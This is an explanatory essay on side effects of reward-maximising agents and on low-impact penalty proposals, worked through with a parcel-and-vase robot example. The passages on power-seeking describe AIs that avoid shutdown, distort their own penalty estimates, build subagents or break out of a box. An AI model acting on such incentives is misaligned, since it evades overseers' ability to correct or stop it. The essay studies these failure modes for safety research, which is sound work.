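# Side effects of reward-maximising agents that change the probabilities of outcomes

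## How maximising expected utility moves probability between outcomes

An agent that maximises expected reward makes some outcomes more probable and others less probable, including outcomes that its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, does not cover. Artificial intelligence researchers call a change a side effect if the agent causes it, the task does not require it, and the reward function does not score it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gives the usual example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase in its way.

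Designers who think of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could find and penalise every such disruption. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats this difficulty as a version of the "frame problem", the puzzle of how to state everything that an action changes or leaves alone. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of the world may already reflect what people prefer, and random disturbances tend to make it worse.

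Some definitions of side effects involve more judgement than others. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP that a side effect is an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) considers only undesired effects that the agent's model omits, such as dirt on a rug when a robot pushes a box over it. The paper also defines a function that gives the probability of the unwanted event for each sequence of states and actions in a given environment. Much of the harm that an agent does may be an increase in the probability of an unwanted event, such as a vase breaking.

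### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is a complete description, at a chosen level of detail, of how things turn out. Agents rarely control the outcome fully. Each available action yields a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes, and the share of the total probability that a lottery gives to an outcome or a set of outcomes is the probability mass of that outcome or set. A utility function u attaches a number to every outcome. The expected utility of action a is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities p_a in its lottery:

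EU(a) = p_a(x₁)·u(x₁) + p_a(x₂)·u(x₂) + …

A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. Probabilities add up to one, so an action that raises the probability of one outcome must lower the total probability of the others by the same amount.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function. Their theorem does not fix the function's scale or zero point, because doubling every utility or adding five to each would not change the agent's choices.

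Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards that arrive step by step, fits the same description. One run of the agent is a trajectory, a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and its total reward (the "return") is

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where the discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less. Treat whole trajectories as the outcomes and the return as their utility. A policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, then yields a lottery over trajectories, and its expected total reward is an expected utility. Two trajectories with the same return are equally good by this standard, whatever else happened along the way.

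Training on a reward function does not guarantee an agent that maximises it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) points out that reward adjusts the agent's network during training, and that the resulting agent may pursue something other than reward in unfamiliar situations. The argument below concerns agents that do maximise their reward function.

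### A parcel and a vase

A robot must deliver a parcel, and a vase stands beside the shortest path. If nobody switches the robot on, someone else may still deliver the parcel, and the vase may break anyway. The default distribution gives the probability of each outcome when the robot stays off. If the robot is switched on, it can take a careful route around the vase or a fast route past it.

| | Default | Careful route | Fast route |
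| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivered, vase intact | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Delivered, vase broken | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Undelivered, vase intact | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Undelivered, vase broken | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Expected utility (1 for delivery, 0 otherwise) | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Total chance of a broken vase | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The careful route moves 0.70 of probability from "undelivered, vase intact" to "delivered, vase intact" and leaves the other two outcomes unchanged. The fast route moves almost all the probability out of the undelivered outcomes, but 0.30 of what it moves goes to "delivered, vase broken". The maximiser takes the fast route because its expected utility is higher (0.95 versus 0.85), and the chance of a broken vase rises from 0.10 to 0.38.

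The utility function gives the vase no weight, so it neither favours nor penalises breakage. The fast route's expected utility is higher because of its extra 0.10 probability of delivery, and is unaffected by its extra 0.28 probability of breakage. Any gain in delivery probability is enough, however small, so the agent would still choose a fast route that delivered with probability 0.8501 over the careful one, even if it broke the vase every time.

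Including the vase in the utility function helps only if its weight is large enough. Suppose the designers add w for an intact vase. The careful route then has an expected utility of 0.85 + 0.90w and the fast route 0.95 + 0.62w, so the robot goes around the vase only when w exceeds 0.10/0.28, or about 0.36.

Whether the extra breakage is unnecessary depends on the task. The careful route is enough if the parcel only has to be delivered with reasonable reliability, but the fast route is needed if delivery must be as probable as possible. Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user set a "slack", which is the loss of expected task reward the user will accept to avoid side effects. A slack of 0.10 allows the careful route here. In their rug example, a user might set a small slack because they prefer a dirty rug to a robot that takes ten times as long.

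Scarcity makes side effects worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which a person values, under a constraint that prevents them all from rising without limit. The agent's reward depends on only some of them. In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute left out of the reward has fallen to its lowest possible value there. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the room this frees under the constraint to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

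That may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which it is harmful. Loosely, suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then optimising the incomplete reward eventually takes the person's utility below any given level, provided that a left-out attribute can fall far enough. They illustrate this with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the reward included only the first two, total utility rose for a while, levelled off and then fell. Utility also eventually fell with every other pair of attributes.

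A possible remedy in the same model is for the agent to hold every attribute left out of its reward at its starting value. If the reward also matched the person's utility for the remaining attributes, each gain in reward would be a gain for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it is difficult to require this for a large and unknown set of attributes. They expect that early attempts, which restrict changes to the overall state of the world, will remain hard to make robust.

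### Measuring the size of a shift

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed a measure of how strongly an agent steers the world in his 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power*. Count the possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's preferences, as the one it achieved. Divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take minus the base-2 logarithm. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes gives 2/8, or two bits of optimisation power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, replaces the count with the default distribution:

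optimisation power of x = −log₂(default probability of doing at least as well as x)

Delivery has a default probability of 0.15, so each delivery scores about 2.7 bits. A failed delivery scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good. An action's power is the average score over its lottery, which is 2.60 bits for the fast route and 2.33 for the careful one. Neither figure depends on whether the vase breaks. If outcomes were instead ranked by a preference for broken vases, the fast route would score 1.26 bits, compared with 0.33 for the default distribution. Whether a lottery counts as strong optimisation or collateral damage can therefore depend on how the outcomes are ordered.

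Yudkowsky connected this with thermodynamics. Suppose a switch decides whether the world survives, and its setting is unknown. Forcing it to the right position removes one bit of disorder from the switch, and the second law requires that bit to go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. This kind of optimisation works because preferences divide the world into variables that matter and variables that can absorb the disorder. A side effect arises when the agent's utility function gets that division wrong and treats something people value as a variable that can absorb disorder.

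Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes, so it can rank actions differently from expected utility. For example, three outcomes might be equally probable by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has a higher expected utility than a coin toss between the best and the worst (3 versus 2), but a lower score on Yudkowsky's measure (0.58 bits versus 0.79).

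*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a fix that uses utilities directly, but it also fails. The proposed measure is based on the share of default expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Adding an imaginary outcome with probability zero and a low enough utility brings the measured power as close to zero as one likes.

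A proof shows how little room is left. Consider a measure of an action's optimisation that meets six conditions:

- It varies continuously with its inputs.
- Rescaling the utilities does not change it.
- Adding a constant to the utilities does not change it.
- It is zero when the action leaves expected utility at its default level.
- Higher expected utility always gives a higher value.
- A random mixture of two actions scores the corresponding average of their scores.

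The averaging condition makes the measure an expected value of some score for each outcome. The measure also ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that score is the utility function with a different scale and zero point. The measure is therefore the rise in expected utility above the default, multiplied by a positive factor. For the parcel robot, it is 0.80 times this factor for the fast route and 0.70 times the same factor for the careful one. Some choice of factor might still be useful, but for a given default and utility function the measure ranks actions in the same order as expected utility.

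The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition. His measure is the smallest disturbance of the default distribution that would reach an expected utility at least as high as the action's. He measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Matching the fast route's 0.95 chance of delivery takes at least 3.1 bits of disturbance, whereas the fast route itself causes 3.9. Under the least disturbed distribution, the vase still breaks with probability 0.32, because that distribution keeps the proportions of the default, in which a third of deliveries involve a breakage.

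All these measures depend on a default distribution, and a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right one is the entire problem. The objection seems fair for real environments, where there is no agreed answer to what would have happened anyway. Formal work has since taken other directions too, such as measuring how goal-directed a system is with respect to a known utility function or a whole class of them (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*).

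### Outcomes that many utility functions favour

The parcel robot had one particular utility function, whereas Turner and Tadepalli asked which actions tend to be best across many utility functions. In their simplest example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or right, where he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and a maximiser goes right in the other four.

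Their general result concerns "retargetable" decision rules. A rule takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and selects from a set of outcomes. It is retargetable from set A to set B if, whenever a parameter leads it to A, rearranging that parameter leads it to B. Suppose there are n such rearrangements, all of them produce permissible parameters, and no two produce the same one. Then, within every family of rearranged parameters, at least n times as many lead the rule to B as lead it to A.

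The result applies to any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, not only maximisation, as long as B contains n "copies" of A. Such rules include minimising expected utility and choosing at random among all options whose expected utility is above some threshold. A copy is made by swapping the labels of outcomes in A's lotteries, and the swap must leave the full set of options unchanged.

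This matters for side effects because an agent that stays in operation can usually reach more outcomes than one that is switched off. Under the theorem's assumptions, most utility functions therefore assign higher expected utility to lotteries in which shutdown is less likely, including utility functions whose designers never considered shutdown.

But the theorem's assumptions are demanding. No relabelling of the four outcomes turns the careful route's probabilities into the fast route's, so the theorem does not apply to the robot's choice between them. "Most" also refers to a count of rearranged utility functions, not to the chance that a designer will pick one of them. And the agent must be competent enough to reach the extra outcomes. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, far more final screens lie outside the first room than inside it, yet Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep-learning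 agent, never leaves that room under any of the item-based rewards they consider. They suggest that better algorithms will be more retargetable, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives similarly qualified support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. It says the claim may have little predictive value, since one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

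### Proposed constraints

Four kinds of proposal aim to limit these shifts. Armstrong and Levinstein, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), would subtract from the agent's utility a penalty that grows as the world departs from how it would have been without the agent. Krakovna's relative reachability penalises the agent for making states harder to reach than they would be if it did nothing. Other researchers would keep the agent's actions close to a trusted distribution, such as imitated human behaviour. A fourth proposal is to make the agent neutral between specified classes of outcome, so that it will not give up anything it values to move probability between them. Sceptics, including Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), reply that a penalty on change cannot separate harmful effects from harmless or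 welcome ones without some account of what people value.

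## Penalising change in the distribution itself

Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* gives the agent the utility

U = u − μR

where u is the utility of the task, R is the impact penalty and μ is the penalty weight. R measures how far the distribution over possible worlds given that the AI is on lies from the distribution given that it stayed off.

This approach spares the designer from writing a list of prohibitions, which would have to grow with the AI's capability. An AI told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet, and one told to cure a person's cancer could kill her along with the tumour. Both plans change the world a great deal. If R captures these changes, even a crude goal such as making paperclips becomes fairly safe, because the AI makes a few paperclips and leaves the rest of the world alone.

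Naiff and Goel's review of such proposals, *Low-impact agency* (2023), gives further reasons for optimism. People probably agree more about which changes are large than about which are good. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Designers can also err in a safe direction, since an AI that overestimates its impact does less than it could. Finally, R depends on the state of the world, not on who caused it, so the AI gains nothing by building a second machine to do the damage.

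### The noisy wire and the bounded goal

The probability of an event A given that the AI stays off is P(A and off)/P(off), which is undefined if the AI is certain to start. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore send the start signal through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X for the event that it doesn't. Both P(A|X) and P(A|¬X) are then defined. The designers can still make X almost certain, because making ¬X unlikely doesn't change what would probably happen given ¬X.

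If the signal fails, though, the designers will probably notice and try again, so the "off" world becomes one in which the AI starts a little late. Armstrong and Levinstein point to separate methods for making the AI disregard later attempts. They would also put the AI in a sealed box, to keep everyone outside from knowing whether it is running rather than to contain it. This is meant to stop the AI's mere existence from affecting the world while still letting its decisions do so.

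The task utility u must have an upper bound, and the agent must be able to get close to it easily. If u counted paperclips without limit, a plan that made enough of them would outweigh any finite penalty. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier post by Armstrong, caps the count at a thousand. If u lies between 0 and 1 and inaction carries no penalty, the agent will never choose an action whose weighted penalty μR exceeds 1, since no success at the task could make up for it. Armstrong and Levinstein say that R has no upper bound, but several of their definitions of R cannot exceed 1, and with those μ must be large enough to deter the agent.

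### Chaos and the election breakfast

Everything an AI does or refrains from doing alters the positions of particles across the whole future. Most of these changes do not matter, but some lead to changes that do. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins by one vote. A comparison of the actual world with the world where the AI stayed off would show a different government. Before the election, however, the AI had no reason to expect apricots to help Alice, so her chance of winning was about the same whether the AI was on or off. They count the breakfast as low impact because many other trivial events could have swung an election that close.

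*The mathematics of reduced impact* requires estimating each probability first and subtracting afterwards. If a hurricane strikes Florida with probability 0.5 whether or not the AI runs, the difference between the probabilities is zero. But if we independently sample a world with the AI and a world without it, exactly one of them has the hurricane half the time. Naiff and Goel restate the proposal for reinforcement learning and suggest, as one possible distance, the expected value of the largest difference between the features of the actual state and those of the baseline state. That formula takes the difference before averaging, so it can give a penalty of 0.5 for the hurricane to an AI that has changed no probabilities.

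In the comments under Armstrong's post, one critic rejected the whole approach, predicting that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects. A defender replied that chaotic effects mostly vanish when one looks at probabilities. Suppose a hurricane depends on whether an odd number of small events happen. If there are n other events, all independent and with probability p, then changing one known event shifts the probability of the hurricane by (1 − 2p)ⁿ. With a thousand other events of probability 0.01, that is about two in a billion. The shift therefore remains tiny unless the AI knows the outcomes of nearly all the other events.

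Another commenter then gave an example that does not depend on weather. Someone asks an AI whether a certain program halts. The answer amounts to proving a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. The AI can foresee that its answer will change history. The defender proposed counting only effects outside the box during the next hour, and destroying everything but the answer before anyone reads it. The commenter asked whether the impact measure still contributed anything, given a one-hour horizon, a short output and a destroyed computer. The defender replied that the measure discourages the AI from breaking out within the hour to seize its reward. The argument about chaos seems right, but it does not cover an AI whose useful work has large, foreseeable consequences.

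More capable agents also predict better. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that an agent with a very good physics engine will foresee more of its actions' consequences, and so face a larger penalty for ordinary movements. The paper does not recommend weakening the agent's predictions, since the agent needs them to avoid harm.

If a measure does assign every action the maximum impact, the result depends entirely on μ. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes one possible result, in which an AI that will disturb every air molecule in the atmosphere anyway may as well steer them into a lightning strike on a target. In the parcel example, setting R to 1 for both routes makes the robot take the fast route if μ is below 0.80 and do nothing if it is above. The article also raises the concern that, if the penalty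 covers only foreseeable effects, an AI might be able to release poison so long as it did not know who would be hurt. A variable that counted illnesses would capture this harm without identifying the victims, but only if someone had put it on the list.

### Twenty billion questions

That list is central to the definition of R which Armstrong and Levinstein develop first. A complete description of the world records whether the AI ran, so no world is possible both given X and given ¬X. They solve this by coarse-graining, which means treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen set of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. V_w stands for the values of all these variables in world w, and worlds with the same values form one cell.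 The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

The AI estimates the variables' probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure them. The variables also do not need perfect definitions. "The Shanghai stock exchange" can be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even if the exchange does not exist and the signal is noise. The designers must leave out anything tied directly to X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, but may include the surrounding county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to stand out. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that, with millions or billions of variables, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. They concede that an AI which already controlled the world could set every variable to any value it wanted, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains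 that control.

The maximum is a poor choice for so many cells. If a fair coin toss unrelated to the AI is added to the list of variables, every cell splits into two equal halves, so every change in probability halves and μ has to double to have the same effect. Ten such coins divide R by 1,024. Given enough variables, an AI could move all the probability from one vast set of cells to another without changing any single cell noticeably. R would still be large for an AI that forced the world into one definite state, because that cell's probability would rise towards 1. Armstrong and Levinstein mention "softer" versions of the maximum. *The mathematics of reduced impact* sums the differences over all cells, and adding an irrelevant coin does not change that sum.

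### Utilities, traces and shapes

A second definition asks how much it matters to know that the AI is on. Armstrong and Levinstein take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, meant to include roughly everything people might care about, and a large set F of facts compatible with both X and ¬X. Then

R = max |E(u′|S, X) − E(u′|S, ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over every utility function u′ in 𝒰 and every collection S of facts from F. If learning that the AI is on never changes any of these expectations much, the AI has low impact. The set must leave out utility functions that care directly about whether the AI runs.

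Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the scale of a utility function arbitrary, so the designers must also decide how to scale each one. Multiplying one of them by ten multiplies its contribution to R by ten. Another problem is that if F contains enough detail about the atmosphere, some collection S will make the hurricane depend on X after all, and the maximum will pick out that collection. Finally, if the task utility u belongs to 𝒰, R is at least as large as the action's gain in u, so with any μ above 1 the agent does best by doing nothing.

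A third definition equates low impact with leaving no trace. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and appears in no surviving record probably had little impact. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, an earlier post, imagines an AI that builds a paperclip in a box containing an antimatter bomb, which goes off after an hour. With the box gone, a lasting trace would mean that something had got out. Armstrong and Levinstein take g to be an event in some slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on, and b to be background information from before X. Their measure is

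R = E′(|P(g|X, b) − P(g|¬X, b)|)

Here P gives the probabilities an ideal observer would assign, and E′ is the AI's own expectation, since the AI can only estimate what that observer would conclude.

An ideal observer with all the evidence might always detect the AI. The proposal therefore gives the observer only a random share ρ of the evidence, and measures how large ρ must be before the expected ratio between the two probabilities exceeds 10 in either direction. An AI that has remade the world can be detected from a small sample. As printed, the formula sets R equal to that share, so the penalty is smaller for a more conspicuous AI. It would have to use 1 − R, or something like it, to discourage conspicuous changes.

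A single unlikely trace can also inflate the expected ratio. If the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving a trace that would otherwise have a one-in-ten-million chance of existing, that trace alone adds 10 to the expected ratio. Arbital describes Yudkowsky's alarm at a similar proposal, in which the penalty was a fraction whose denominator could come close to zero. The agent would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. Harm can also occur without leaving a lasting trace. If someone sweeps up a broken vase and throws it away, there may be little to find after fifty years.

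Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing the two distributions without specifying what the worlds in them contain. One option is to compare their shapes, such as their variance or the height of their peaks, on the assumption that a powerful AI would make the future unusually predictable. They warn that an AI might highly optimise the world and still produce a distribution with the right shape. The parcel example shows this on a small scale. The careful route swaps the default probabilities of "delivered, vase intact" and "undelivered, vase intact" and leaves the others unchanged, so a penalty on shape alone would be zero. The penalty would also be zero for a reckless route that gave 0.80 to "delivered, vase broken", 0.10 to "delivered, vase intact" and 0.05 to each of the others. The robot would prefer the reckless route because it delivers with probability 0.90.

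Another way is to use a divergence. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is

KL(p‖q) = sum over x of p(x)·ln(p(x)/q(x))

The KL divergence from p to q is infinite if some x is possible under p but impossible under q. Without coarse-graining, every world that is possible given X is impossible given ¬X, and vice versa. The divergence is then infinite in both directions whatever the AI does, so it is the same whether the AI makes a paperclip or causes a catastrophe. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest looking among the bounded Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes the sum of squared differences, but leave open whether any of them would work. Coarse-graining makes KL divergence usable as long as the AI cannot bring about a cell that was impossible without the AI.

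### The parcel robot under each measure

The parcel robot example shows how these penalties affect a choice. The robot can take the careful route, take the fast route or stay inactive. Staying inactive has an expected utility of 0.15 and no penalty.

| Penalty R | Careful route | Fast route | Values of μ that select the careful route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest difference over the four outcomes | 0.70 | 0.78 | None |
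| Largest difference over all utility functions between 0 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | None (all options tie at μ = 1) |
| Sum of squared differences | 0.98 | 0.95 | None |
| KL divergence from the default, in nats | 1.456 | 1.667 | About 0.473 to 0.481 |
| Largest difference, counting only the vase | 0 | 0.28 | Any above about 0.36 |

When the penalty is measured by the largest difference over outcomes, the careful route is worth 0.85 − 0.70μ and the fast route 0.95 − 0.78μ. The careful route is worth more than the fast one only when μ exceeds 1.25, but the robot stays still once μ passes 1.03, because inactivity is then worth more than either route. As μ falls from a high value, the first action to become better than inactivity is the one with the greatest gain in utility per unit of penalty. Here that is the fast route, which gains 0.80 for a penalty of 0.78, or 1.03 per unit, while the careful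 route gains 1 per unit.

The problem is that almost all of the penalty comes from delivering the parcel. A third route might deliver with the same probability as the fast one, 0.95, but shift the fast route's extra 0.30 probability of a broken vase to an intact one. Its penalty would be 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the fast route, and its KL divergence would be 1.888, compared with 1.667. Both measures increase when an action concentrates more probability on an outcome that used to be rare, and the fast route's chance of breaking the vase spreads that probability out a little.

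KL divergence does select the careful route, but only within a very narrow band. The band depends on the direction of the comparison, because KL(p‖q) generally differs from KL(q‖p). Taking the divergence of the default from the robot's distribution widens it to between 0.080 and 0.481. This improvement is unrelated to the vase and occurs because this direction heavily penalises making a common outcome rare. The fast route reduces the probability of "undelivered, vase intact" from 0.80 by default to 0.02.

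Counting only the vase solves the problem, because the careful route then has no penalty and no value of μ is too large. But the designers can only do this if they already know that the vase matters, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. They might instead use a long list of variables that leaves out delivery, but the penalty would still count the delivered parcel's effects on the recipient and the neighbours.

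### Lowering the penalty weight

Armstrong and Levinstein advise against relying on the obvious way to choose μ, which is to start so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. The AI might stay inactive for a million steps, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans add that, for any fixed step size, the safe range may be too narrow to hit.

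The parcel robot example confirms them, for two different reasons. Under the largest difference over outcomes, there is no safe range of μ. If μ starts at 2 and is lowered by 0.1 at a time, the robot is inactive at 1.1 and takes the fast route at 1.0, and smaller steps would not help. Under KL divergence, a safe range exists but is less than 0.008 wide. Steps of 0.05 skip it, taking the robot from inactivity at 0.50 to the fast route at 0.45, and only steps shorter than the range are sure to land in it. When R counts only the vase, the robot takes the careful route from the start, so lowering μ at all would be a mistake.

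Limiting R can work when penalising it fails. Lindner and colleagues note that μ acts as the multiplier of an implied constraint, but the penalty and the constraint are not interchangeable when there are only a few options. If the designers forbid any action whose largest difference exceeds 0.75, the robot takes the careful route, which no value of μ would make it do. This assumes that the robot cannot randomise. With a limit of 0.70, a robot that took the fast route just under nine times in ten and otherwise stayed off would stay within the limit and deliver with probability 0.87, compared with 0.85 for the careful route.

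Other penalties have caused similar problems in experiments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) trained agents to build and remove patterns in environments based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Stronger impact penalties almost always reduced performance, and no single weight was clearly the best. On one difficult task, fairly mild penalties almost stopped the agent from finding the exit and made it no safer. *RLVP* (2026) reports that trained policies can collapse into inaction, partly because every attempt at the task fails during one stage of training. A penalty is then often the only signal that can change the policy, and the easiest way to avoid it is to stop acting. *RLVP* recommends penalising specific bad actions that a program can check for, such as a destructive command, and never penalising a lack of progress. Its penalties apply to actions rather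 than distributions, but its findings suggest that an agent can get stuck doing nothing even at a penalty weight that would suit it once it had learned the task.

Armstrong and Levinstein worry less about the size of the steps than that there might be no level of μ at which the AI does something useful with low impact. If people learn that the AI has done anything at all, they may report and discuss it, and the news could affect economic policy or the development of AI. The AI could foresee some of these effects and count them as part of its impact.

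### Getting useful work from a low-impact agent

Their answer is to exempt the effects that the designers want, which are easier to describe than the ones they fear. The simplest exemption covers the AI's message, O. If the AI stays off, another device sends a random message, so that every O has some probability either way. The penalty then compares worlds in which the message was the same:

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X, O) − P(V_w|¬X, O)|

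A sensible message is strong evidence that the AI is on, but the comparison now takes the message as given and penalises only what the AI does by other routes. The unpenalised message could be the most dangerous thing about a very capable AI.

The exemption can apply to success instead. Suppose the designers want stock market advice. If their fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they will announce that the advice was good. They call this announcement A and condition on it instead of O. The AI must then make the world in which its advice succeeds resemble one in which a random tip succeeded by luck. Such luck should not be too rare. If a random pick from a thousand stocks replaces the AI's advice, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the best performer. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" that makes more likely something that could have happened anyway.

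Penalties that condition on success assume that success without the AI is a safe model for success with it, which is false in the parcel example. When someone else delivers the parcel, the vase breaks a third of the time. When the robot delivers it, the chance of a broken vase is 0.37 on the fast route and 0.06 on the careful one. Conditioning on delivery therefore gives the fast route a penalty of 0.035 and the careful route a penalty of 0.275, because the careful route breaks the vase much less often than ordinary deliveries do. The robot takes the fast route for any μ up to about 23 and does nothing for larger μ.

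A more elaborate scheme uses two AIs. For example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser because saving the Earth has a large impact. So one AI, Alice, supplies the x-coordinate and must have low impact assuming that the other AI, Bob, is off. If Bob is off, the y-coordinate will be wrong and the laser will miss, so a correct x-coordinate changes nothing. Bob supplies the y-coordinate and reasons the same way about Alice. Both give correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. Each AI still has a reason to avoid any other action that would matter if the other were off.

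The scheme fails if the AIs can observe their surroundings. A robot that sees its partner working but must act as if the partner were off has to invent explanations for what it sees, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. Armstrong's post *high impact from low impact* adds that Alice could build a subagent that behaves well if Bob is off and wildly if he is on. A commenter on *link paper on reduced impact ideas* doubted that the scheme was needed. If people have an exact model of the laser and the asteroid, an AI that only does mathematics could solve the problem. If they leave the physics to the AI, the "correct" coordinate might work through some mechanism they did not intend.

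Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could instead learn general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", while assuming that its partner is off, and then apply them to the real situation. But they note that the rule "nothing happens if the partner is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also counts as low impact under that assumption. Although the rule looks contrived, nobody has a reliable way to exclude such concepts.

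The reasoning behind the laser can also arise where it is unwanted. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each can conclude that its own impact is close to zero, because the other would do almost exactly the same thing if it did nothing, even though their combined impact may be very large. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but call this a patch that doesn't prove there are no further problems.

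### Implementations

In 2021 Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet built a working penalty that compares probabilities. Existing methods compared the agent's state with a single baseline state or trajectory, a comparison that fails in chaotic environments. They recommended calculating two probability distributions over states, one given the agent's actions and one given the baseline's, with outside disturbances averaged out of both, and penalising the divergence between them.

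An implementation would also have to prevent the AI from manipulating its own estimates. The AI calculates R from its beliefs, so it could lower the penalty by changing how it forms them. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment when it modified itself. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to distort beliefs is stronger than the familiar incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a distorted model of the world would also free the AI to pursue its goals in the real world.

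No system with this kind of AI-off baseline appears to have followed. Naiff and Goel describe a similar 2022 penalty by Charlie Griffin and colleagues, which also uses a list of features but measures distance between states rather than probabilities. At each step, the penalty is the discount rate γ times the new distance from the baseline, minus the old distance. When these penalties are added up over a run, the intermediate distances cancel and only the final one counts.

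*Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalises the divergence between how often the agent visits each state and how often a base policy does. This keeps the agent near an existing way of behaving, rather than near a world without the agent. The paper also derives a suggested weight for the penalty. If the reward the agent sees has standard deviation σ and a correlation of r with the true reward, the weight is σ√(1 − r²), which falls to zero as r approaches 1. Using the formula requires an estimate of r, and so some knowledge of the true reward. In the experiments, the researchers tried a range of weights, from σ down to a hundredth of σ or less, and reported the true reward that each type of penalty achieved at its best setting.

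## Penalising the loss of options

When the penalty compared whole distributions, most of the parcel robot's penalty came from delivering the parcel. Other proposals instead base the penalty on what the agent can still bring about afterwards. A robot that moves a vase from a table to a shelf can move it back, but if it breaks the vase, it can no longer bring about any future in which the vase is whole.

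*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) defends penalising the loss of options by treating reward design as a game with several rounds. The designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct their mistakes. An early mistake does little harm if the agent can still do well by the corrected function, but correction is useless if the agent has already wrecked the equipment it needs. Nobody knows the correct function in advance, but an agent that loses the ability to pursue one goal often loses the ability to pursue others too. Spilt paint, for example, obstructs every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

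Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do other things in the same place, such as put flowers in the vase. The problem then becomes defining possible future tasks, which is easier than defining side effects.

### Three measures on a small graph

Suppose the vase can be on the table, on the shelf or broken. In one step the robot can move it between the table and the shelf, or break it in either place, but cannot mend it. The vase starts on the table and stays there if the robot does nothing, so "table" is the baseline.

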